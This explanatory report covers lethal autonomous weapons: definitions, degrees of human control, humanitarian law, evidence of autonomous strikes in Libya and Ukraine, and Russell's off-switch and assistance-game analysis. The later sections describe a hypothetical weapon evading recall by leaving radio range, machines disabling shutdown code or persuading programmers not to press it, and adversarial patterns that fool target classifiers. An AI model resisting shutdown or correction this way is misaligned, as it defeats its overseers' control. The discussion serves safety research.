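# Lethal autonomous weapons and human control of military AI systems

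## What is an autonomous weapon, and what can a human control about it?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and headline writers call them "killer robots", but they need not look like robots or contain much artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles closing on a ship, entered service in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that more than twenty states besides the US have adopted it. Guns of this kind mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is changing that by letting weapons recognise more kinds of target in more crowded surroundings.

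States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members negotiate by consensus. AI researchers joined the talks early, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who addressed the diplomats in 2015 (Russell, 2022). In his wider work, Russell asks how people could keep control over machines more capable than themselves, and writers on strategy have asked whether rivalry between states could lead people to lose that control. How far either worry applies to a small drone with a camera and a grenade depends on which parts of an attack the drone carries out and which parts a person still does.

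### One attack, step by step

Armed forces break an attack into steps. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) discusses one military list of these steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A slightly different list makes the human's role easier to see.

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar near a town. A person or a machine has to find the radar, for example by tracing a signal to a hill, and identify it as part of the enemy's air defence and not the airport. They then have to select it from among the other candidates and decide to attack it now, with this weapon, given who is nearby. The weapon then engages the radar, and somebody assesses whether the radar still works.

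| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Homing missile | Loitering munition that hunts alone | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, by video | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person | Machine, against a stored description | Machine proposes, person may check |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine | Machine ranks, person picks |
| Decide | Person | Person | Person, before launch, for anything that fits the description | Person |
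| Engage | Person fires | Machine steers to the target | Machine | A separate weapon |
| Assess | Person | Person | Person, with other sensors | Person, often with software |

A remotely piloted drone carries the camera and the weapon, but a crew elsewhere makes the judgments, so Russell leaves such drones out of his argument. With a homing missile, a person picks the target and fires, and the missile's seeker then guides it there. US policy classifies these "fire and forget" weapons as "semi-autonomous" because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) explains, a person has already identified the target.

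A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target. Some designs send video to an operator, who chooses what to hit. The Israeli Harpy searches for radar signals and dives on the source without an operator's approval. Its operator decides before launch to attack enemy radars in general, but no one chooses the particular radar it hits.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person gives the order to attack. Sari argues that only autonomous weapons fall under the rules for weapons, because they apply force themselves, while decision-support software informs a person's decision to use it. In practice, an army can link machines so that software proposes a target, an officer approves it and a homing missile carries out the attack. This arrangement does not count as an autonomous weapon, even though machines perform nearly every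 step in the table.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described by its place in a "loop". A person is in the loop if the weapon needs that person's approval for each attack. A person on the loop can only stop an attack that the weapon has started or is about to start. A person out of the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack.

Real weapons fit these labels badly. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area, and that the commander who switched it on can also switch off. The entry classes the gun as out-of-the-loop because it still selects and engages targets by itself, but treats the difference between "on" and "out" as one of degree. That seems right, because how much control a switch gives depends on how much time a person has to reach it and how much information they have in that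 time. Against an incoming missile, they may have almost none of either.

The term "semi-autonomous" adds to the confusion because the Congressional Research Service uses it for weapons with a human in the loop, while *Warfare* uses it for weapons with a human on the loop. The US definition of an autonomous weapon is the one to keep in mind. It avoids this problem by expressly including weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop counts as autonomous.

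### Autonomous at what?

Russell explains autonomy with a chess program. People write the program and someone presses "start", but within a few moves the game reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and the program chooses its own moves. It does this without self-awareness or ill will. An autonomous weapon works in the same way. Which target it attacks depends on what its camera records after launch, which the operator cannot know when launching it.

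Russell's comparison can be extended. A chess program selects its moves but nothing else. It cannot choose its opponent, switch to draughts or decide that it should lose, because people set the rules and defined what counts as winning. So it makes little sense to ask whether the program is autonomous without specifying the task, and the same is true of weapons. An aircraft may take off, navigate and land by itself while a pilot chooses every target, whereas a landmine cannot move but explodes without anyone choosing the victim.

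Lundgren and Wood conclude that a useful description has to name the functions a machine performs alone. Software that follows a target a person has identified worries them much less than software that finds a target and hands it to a person to follow. They also object to saying that machines "decide" anything, because they think machines only execute processes. Russell is willing to use the word for his chess program. The disagreement may matter for blame, but in either case no person picked the particular target that was attacked.

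Sari distinguishes the category of target from the individual targets within it. The operator of a radar-hunting munition chooses the category, and also limits where the munition can search by choosing when and where to launch it. The munition then finds an individual target. Sari therefore denies that target selection is ever fully automatic, and thinks lawyers should look at how the operator and machine divide the work instead of arguing over the verbs in a definition.

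### How the definition decides what a ban would cover

States have argued over which verbs should define an autonomous weapon. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter on the talks from Reaching Critical Will, lists whether "identify" should appear alongside "select and engage" among the most debated issues of a week in September 2025. The wording matters because a treaty can restrict only what its definition covers, and the proposed definitions differ greatly.

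The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US paper for the Geneva talks, notes that the US definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The Department's definition is very broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers landmines and, read literally, even a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda.

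Britain went the other way. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that the country had no such weapons and did not mean to develop any. Russell took this apart before a House of Lords committee. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) he described Britain as "not denying itself anything except for weapons that may never exist". (By then the ministry had softened its wording, though not as far as the American version.)

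The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the US definition, so a ban on autonomous weapons would cover it. Under the 2017 British definition, the same ban would not cover it, because an autonomous weapon must understand intent and the Harpy only matches signals to a description. If a weapon counted as autonomous only when nobody could recall it after launch, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a radio link and an abort button, even if nobody would have time to press it.

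A demanding definition can also bias the debate towards a ban. The philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states to pursue a goal, and may also be able to change its own rules. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test a weapon that rewrites its behaviour in the field well enough to show that its use would be lawful. Defining autonomous weapons this way would therefore make them illegal by definition and settle the debate in advance. This objection is strong against weapons that change their own rules, but weaker against those that change only their internal states, since almost any computer does that as it works.

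The CCW's group of governmental experts has now agreed on a broad definition of autonomous weapons. Its chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without an operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the adoption that whether a weapon is covered depends on its capabilities, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is still covered if a person set the category of target. The chair contrasted a category with a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation.

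The Harpy therefore seems to meet the definition because radars have crews, although its makers built it to destroy equipment. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is also too broad because it may cover even purely defensive guns, since debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground. Russell, by contrast, classes antimissile systems as autonomous but not lethal. The group calls its text a working characterisation, and it does not commit anyone to a ban.

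### Three rules that already apply

Every weapon, autonomous or not, is subject to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target fighters and military objects but not civilians, so a gunner may fire on a tank but not on the civilian bus behind it. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, so attackers may not flatten a full block of flats to kill one sniper on the roof. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, so a commander who would lose nothing by waiting for a market to close must wait.

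These rules assume that somebody checks the target, but the timing of that check is difficult with an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete it before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible when the operator has chosen only a category of target, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and at launch nobody knows which object that will be. The judgement about proportionality depends on a verified target, so the operator cannot complete that either. This matters less on an empty sea, where a category such as "incoming missile" settles almost everything in advance, than in a town, where "armed man" settles very little.

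*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) uses this variation to argue that distinction limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The argument works for distinction, because a single lawful use disproves the claim that every use is unlawful, but it does not address the other two rules. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that engineers already run tests resembling a test for distinction, but that he could not see how to test for proportionality in a laboratory because it depends so heavily on the wider military situation.

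### Three ways to lose control

The control problem is how to keep power over machines that pursue objectives more capably than people do. Russell told the Lords that it is hard to hold power for ever over entities more powerful than oneself. A machine that is good at reaching a goal that differs from what people want may try to overcome their attempts to correct it, even if it is not conscious and hates no one. Chess programs do not pose this problem because they can act only on the board.

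Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse this problem with two others. One is misidentification, where the operator intends something lawful but the machine mistakes one object for another. Researchers have made an image classifier label a plastic turtle a rifle by adding faint markings to the turtle, and Russell warned the committee that an enemy could print patterns on lampposts so that a weapon takes them for tanks.

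In deliberate misuse, unlike misidentification, the weapon attacks the people it was programmed to attack. Russell imagines someone programming a swarm of small armed drones to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city. Better recognition would prevent many misidentifications, but it would make this massacre more efficient. He therefore came to regard the early campaign's focus on accidental targeting, with its example of children holding toy guns, as a strategic mistake.

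The remaining failure is a weapon that pursues an objective its users cannot correct. Even a weapon with no intelligence can fail this way. A munition without a radio link, for example, will keep searching for radars after the two sides have signed a ceasefire. Adding a link solves that problem, but not the one that the control problem describes, in which the machine understands enough about its operators to work around the link. Nothing about the Harpy or the Phalanx suggests such an ability, and Russell's case for banning small anti-personnel weapons does not depend on it. He expects those weapons to do what the people who launch them want.

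## What do weapons in use already decide for themselves?

Weapons that pick their own targets have mostly attacked missiles and radars. The evidence that they have also attacked people is newer and much thinner, and the best-known cases come from Libya and Ukraine.

| Weapon | What the machine chooses | What a person chooses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and air-defence guns | Which incoming missile or aircraft to shoot | When to switch the gun on | Strong: decades of open service |
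| Harpy loitering munition | Which radar to hit | Search area and category of target | Strong: the maker advertises it |
| Bullfrog, a US anti-drone gun | Where to aim | Possibly each shot | Unclear on who fires |
| Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, with lock-on | How to steer at the end | The individual target | Fairly good: mass use |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Probably the individual target | Launch and mission | Fair: captured drones |
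| Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Which object at a petrol station | The petrol station | Fairly good: readable software |
| Ukrainian test drones, about 2024 | Anything it recognised in an area | The area | Weak: one drone-maker's account |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: one confidential source |

### Guns and radar hunters

Missiles are easy for a ship's defensive gun to recognize, because very few harmless things fly at a warship that fast. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the Geneva talks in August 2021 that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons in similarly restricted ways, against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the Committee's legal casebook, reprints the statement.

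The Harpy has more freedom than a ship's gun. It can circle for up to nine hours waiting for a radar to transmit, because crews often switch their radars off to avoid attracting such weapons. Its maker markets it as "an autonomous weapon for all weather". Its target is distinctive. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, pointed out that a child walking down the street does not have a high-powered radar in their backpack. A weapon that recognises targets by camera lacks this protection, because a child is easier to mistake for a soldier than for a radar.

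The Bullfrog is a newer gun, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. Elliot Winter, a lawyer at Newcastle University, writes that it detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, he gives it as an example of an autonomous weapon already in the field, but he does not mention who fires it. If a marine has to approve each shot, the Bullfrog falls outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon.

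### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later a UN panel of experts wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The panel attributed these attacks to unmanned combat aircraft or to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Several news outlets then reported that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time.

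The panel's text supports much less than that. The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The sentence about programming describes what the drones could do without a link, but the panel never wrote that the link was off during a particular attack or that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. James Vincent of The Verge applied the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces, but in the panel's paragraph it refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, noted that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it even harder to trace a death to any one weapon. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* points to a footnote in which the panel credits the claim to a single confidential source.

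The Turkish denials do not settle the matter either. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. That is hard to reconcile with STM's own website, which, Aviation Week reported, described an autonomous mode in which software identifies the target. The Turkish defence official İsmail Demir made a narrower point in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, saying that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order. Even if they do, Libyans flying Turkish drones may not have followed it.

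STM has since become more open about what the Kargu can do. In a promotional video, STM (2025) showed six Kargu drones detecting a mock vehicle and a group of personnel, then dividing the targets among themselves. This staged demonstration is decent evidence of what the software can do in 2025, but not of how anyone used an earlier version in 2020.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thinks trying to identify the first killing by a robot is misguided. In Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asks instead whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians, and whether it could recognise someone who was wounded or trying to surrender. These are better questions, especially about an attack on retreating troops. But nobody can answer them for Libya without first knowing whether a person was watching through the drone's camera.

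### How jamming led to drones that finish alone

In Ukraine the push towards autonomy came from radio jamming. An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. Defenders put jammers near what they want to protect, so the pilot tends to lose the picture near the end of the flight, when the pilot needs it most.

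One remedy is a cable. Some drones unreel a long optical fibre behind them, which a radio jammer cannot affect, but the fibre adds weight and leaves less room for explosives. The other remedy is to let the drone complete the attack without its pilot. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes how the Molniya does this. (Kateryna Bondar works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS, a research institute in Washington.)

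The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it on the screen and locks on. From then on, a computer on the drone follows that part of the image. A simple tracker looks for the same patch of pixels in each new frame, measures how far the patch has drifted from the centre of the picture, and steers the drone to bring it back. A drone that keeps flying forward with the target in the centre should eventually hit it. The drone continues towards the target even if the radio link fails on the way.

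Bondar writes that the Molniya's software follows contrast and movement and does not classify objects, so it would presumably follow a tractor as readily as a tank. The pilot alone identifies the target, before locking on. A Molniya used this way is therefore a cheap homing missile rather than an autonomous weapon, although a pilot who has lost the link can no longer call off the attack.

The Molniya is also very cheap. Made of foam and plywood, it reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs around $5,000. The Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone for similar jobs, costs about $50,000. Bondar cites reports of some 2,200 launches of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions, Bondar says.

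Ukrainian units use similar guidance. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment told journalists that his unit's drones can lock on to a target, track it and steer the last metres themselves, Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports. He said the unit uses no drones that select and attack targets without an operator. Government policy also requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming the target, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*.

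The best-known figure for how much the guidance helps comes from Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* quotes her as saying that these systems often need "one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine". If each target takes one successful hit, the hit rate rises from about 11–13% to 50–100%. This conversion is rough, and the original claim is only about what often happens. The figure also counts drones used per target, so it doesn't measure how often a drone hit the wrong thing.

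### Drones that search for a target

Lock-on guidance still needs a pilot to find the target. In June 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that either side had got much further. In a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) described a race to automate targeting and escape jamming, but she titled the report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ten months later Bondar judged, mainly on the evidence of the V2U, that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat.

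The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and flies 40 to 60 kilometres. Examples that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have stayed in contact. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication. They had a Jetson Orin, a small but powerful computer made by Nvidia, which reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for finding objects in images.

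The missing modem alone proves only that nobody steered the drone after launch. A missile flying to fixed coordinates does not need a modem either. A camera and a computer could also be there for navigation, since satellite positioning often fails near the front. The claim that the V2U picks its own targets therefore depends heavily on the software. Bondar writes that the network recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from contrast, shape and motion, without classifying them by meaning. This may understate what the network does, because YOLO-family networks normally attach a label such as "car" or "person" to each object they detect.

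In the most dramatic V2U incident, in May 2025, a group of seven drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar reads this as autonomous target selection, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The drones intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been able to intervene in May. Someone on the ground could also have seen the drones circle and dive, but would have needed to know the planned route to tell that they had left it.

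A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left better evidence. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. The Insider, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that it then chose its own target in the last stretch of the flight. Specialists who examined the wreckage believe its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached one because it failed to get round a nearby building. According to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, investigators found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage with the recognition software unencrypted and still readable.

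Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. "First" is doubtful, since Bondar had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties in April. "Fully autonomous" is debatable too. The drone was an autonomous weapon if its target was a propane tank, which it selected itself, but if the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the drone chose only where to strike. In Asia Times, the academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey treat the strike as part of a slide towards full autonomy. That seems a fair description of the trend, though people chose to send an armed drone to a petrol station.

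The strike was probably not a one-off. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said in an interview summarised by Gwara Media (2026) that Russia had begun using AI control in V2Us and new Molniyas that year, and V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a recovered Molniya with a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. This kind of Molniya cannot rely on a pilot to lock on near the target, so it may be more like the V2U than the older Molniyas.

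### The Ukrainian test

Ukraine may already have tested drones that find and attack targets on their own. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar some two years earlier. A Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", searching an area and attacking whatever their software recognised as a target. Nobody could watch the video or call them back. The unit later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and Kokhanovskyy said they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

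Tom's Hardware called Kokhanovskyy's account the most compelling evidence yet that people have died at the sole discretion of an AI. But it is one man's account, and HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes that he did not supervise the test himself. No recording of the attack exists. The unit inferred from the bodies that its drones had killed the soldiers, but many other weapons on that stretch of front could have killed them. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he makes drones and says the government is discussing with companies whether to relax its limits on autonomy. However, he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, which had no obvious reason to want the story told.

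Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy says the army never adopted the method, because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Another reason for restraint, according to Anthony King, a researcher at Exeter quoted by Glavcom, is that human control still works better at this stage of the war.

### The new American command

The United States has treated Ukraine as a lesson in how quickly an army can adapt. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the armed forces' adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. The command does not fully exist yet (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department needs legislation from Congress and aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways to link frontline units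 with engineers and companies so that equipment changes faster.

A four-star officer will lead Autowarcom, the Pentagon's new command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019, so the announcement is a serious sign of where military spending is going. It is not evidence that American weapons have gained new abilities to select targets, because the command can, despite its name, buy thousands of drones that people fly or that wait for a person's approval.

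### The same drone, flown two ways

Most of the evidence about individual attacks comes from wreckage, which shows much more about a drone's capabilities than about how it was used. A drone with both a radio and recognition software can attack under a pilot's control or by itself. Kallenborn said the Kargu-2, for example, would look exactly the same in either mode.

Video does not always show whether a person or software was steering. The Lancet's maker credited it with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and a Lancet operator has told an interviewer that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. Yet Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the naval strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like those of a human pilot. Judging from the flight path was reasonable, but they apparently had little other evidence. An operator's log or a recording of the control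 link would be better, but Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that a drone working without a link may leave neither logs nor video.

This skews the public record. Investigators can spot a missing antenna, so they are most likely to identify autonomy in drones that nobody could have flown by radio. They would probably miss it in a drone whose operator stopped using its radio link. The record also depends on who collects the wreckage. Ukrainians recover Russian drones and have good reason to publicise what they find, while the evidence for Ukraine's restraint comes largely from statements by its officers and officials.

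Even the Zaporizhzhia findings depended on luck. Investigators could read the recognition software because the drone's makers had not encrypted it, and encryption is easy to add.

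## Does the argument for human-compatible AI apply to weapons?

Russell's best-known argument, made in *Human Compatible* (2019), is that people will lose control of very capable machines if they keep building them to pursue fixed objectives. Such machines would resist their operators, which no drone did in the cases from Libya or Ukraine. Russell proposes building machines that remain unsure what people want and therefore let people correct them. The mathematics behind this proposal applies to a weapon that checks with someone before it fires, at least while its radio link works. Much of the rest of his argument fits war badly, and he does not base his own case against autonomous weapons on it.

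### Why a machine might resist a shutdown

Most AI follows what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. But people rarely manage to specify everything they care about. Russell's favourite example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too.

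Suppose an army builds a very capable weapon whose only objective is to destroy as many enemy radars as possible, and headquarters then decides to recall it. The weapon's software predicts that it will destroy three more radars if it stays out and none if it returns. If the software can also predict the effect of a recall and has some way to avoid one, such as flying out of radio range, then avoiding the recall scores better on its objective. This is true even if nobody programmed the weapon to preserve itself. Russell makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

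Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied to such arguments that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answers that a capable enough machine will act to stay switched on even without such an instinct, because staying on helps it achieve almost any objective.

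That answer works only for machines that can represent their own shutdown and influence whether it happens. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They consider it straightforward to make a simple machine stop at the press of a button, but difficult once the machine is intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or talking its programmers out of pressing the button. Russell says much the same about chess programs, which never try to bribe the referee because they are not intelligent enough to think of it. The Harpy is also too simple to think of resisting shutdown.

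### Three principles and a game

Russell's alternative to the standard model has three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything about the future that a person cares about. "Behaviour" is just as broad, and in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) it includes commands, requests and even inaction.

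An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. A human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the machine starts by assigning a probability to each set of preferences the human might have. Whenever the human acts, the machine updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the preferences that best explain the action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. For example, if a commander cancels two strikes near a school, the machine should raise its estimate of how much the commander cares about the school. The human also knows that the machine is learning and can choose actions that teach it.

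Russell points out that if a machine is uncertain about what people want but can never learn more, it may as well average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only when more evidence could arrive, such as a person reaching for the off switch.

### What it is worth to ask

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out how much that evidence is worth. (Russell is one of the colleagues.) A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is u. The human knows u, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three choices:

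- It can act at once, which is worth E[u], the average of u over the robot's probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action if u is positive and stops it if u is negative. The result is therefore max(u, 0), the larger of u and 0, and the value of waiting is its average, E[max(u, 0)].

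For any particular u, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

So asking the human is never worse than the better of acting and switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good. If the human allows the action, nothing is lost, and if the human stops it, the robot has avoided a mistake.

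Suppose a weapon has found what looks like an enemy vehicle, and the probability that the target is lawful is 0.95. Suppose also that an attack is worth +10 in arbitrary units if the target is lawful and −100 if it isn't, so a wrongful attack is ten times as bad as a lawful one is good.

| What the weapon does | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Fires without asking | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
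| Holds fire | – | 0 |
| Asks an operator who never errs | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 | 9.5 |
| Asks an operator who errs 10% of the time, either way | 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 | 8.05 |

Asking the perfect operator scores 5 points more than firing at once, which equals the harm the operator prevents (5% of 100). The fallible operator blocks a tenth of the lawful attacks and approves a tenth of the unlawful ones, but is still well worth asking. With these numbers, asking is better than firing at once if the operator errs less than about 34% of the time.

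That is a large margin, but it requires the operator's answer to depend on the target. If the operator approves everything, the weapon gets 4.5, the same as if it had not asked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that happens to be switched off by lightning, which gives it no information about whether its plan was bad. Unlike the perfect operator, people who accept a machine's suggestions without checking them give it little information about whether those suggestions are good.

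Sometimes a machine should not hand over the decision at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They derive a formula for the trade-off, for a robot whose beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of asking = σ² × (how steeply the human's approval rises with u) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot)

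The robot has more reason to ask when it is more uncertain and when the human's approval closely tracks the value of the action. It has less reason to ask when it strongly favours or opposes the action. The formula depends on the bell curve, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of robot belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

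### When the operator cannot answer

The values in the table apply only when the operator can reply, and jammers often prevent that. Suppose the link works a share q of the time, and the weapon holds fire when no answer comes. Asking the fallible operator is then worth 8.05 × q, which is more than the 4.5 from firing at once only if q is greater than 0.56. Even with a perfect operator, q must be above 0.47. Jamming is usually worst near defended targets, so q for a drone there could easily be below these thresholds.

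The problem is worse when the link is down, because the weapon can then only fire, for an average value of 4.5, or hold fire, for 0. A weapon that maximises average value would therefore ask when it could and fire when it got no answer. A rule to hold fire has to come from outside the game, from a law, an order or a piece of hardware.

That rule has to forbid any attack without approval. If it only forbids firing after an unanswered request, a weapon with a poor link scores best by never requesting approval. Under the rule, the weapon loses 4.5 points for each attack it gives up because of a dead link, which is why armies facing jamming are tempted to drop the rule. Ukraine's defence ministry has imposed something like it, if the drone-maker Kokhanovskyy is right that the ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

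An engineer might try to get the same result by raising the machine's penalty for wrongful attacks. With a penalty above 190 instead of 100, the weapon in the example holds fire by itself when the link fails. But the penalty needed rises with the probability the software assigns to the target being lawful. At a probability of 0.99, it has to exceed 990. A rule against firing without approval works whatever probability the software assigns.

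Delay causes a similar problem. The basic game assumes that asking has no downside, and Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that its main results need this assumption. In the weapon example, asking stops being worthwhile once the delay reduces the payoff by more than 3.55 points. If a missile is a few seconds from a ship, waiting for an answer before firing the ship's gun could lead to the loss of the ship.

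Garber and colleagues (Russell is again a co-author) also drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine does. In their example, an AI assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant has seen which. Only the human knows which system the computer runs. Each of the four combinations is equally likely:

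| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to answer without knowing whether the code is old or new. The human's best policy is then to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which averages 1 point. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. That averages 1.75 points, because old code now also runs on the old system, which adds 3 points in one case out of four. So even with a perfectly rational human and a working link, the machine sometimes acts without permission under the best joint plan.

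A weapon and its operator often each know something the other doesn't. The drone has a close view of the vehicle, while the operator may know about a ceasefire or a friendly patrol. Garber and colleagues prove that if the drone can send the operator everything it observes, the operator can make every decision without reducing the total payoff. With only partial communication, telling the human more makes the machine defer less in some games, so a better video feed won't necessarily keep the operator in charge. These results concern only the total payoff, so someone who thinks a person should approve each killing regardless of the payoff can accept them and still hold that view.

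### Whose preferences does a weapon serve?

Russell's first principle concerns human preferences, which include those of enemy soldiers. A household robot can usually assume that the people around it do not mind its task, such as cooking dinner, but a weapon's task is to do something its targets strongly oppose.

Suppose the weapon has correctly identified a tank with a crew of three, and subtracts 20 points for each crew member's wish to live. The attack that was worth +10 is now worth −50, so the weapon never fires at a tank. Its designers could add points for the lives that destroying the tank might save, but no army would buy a weapon that has to estimate how the battle will go and perhaps judge whether its own side ought to win the war.

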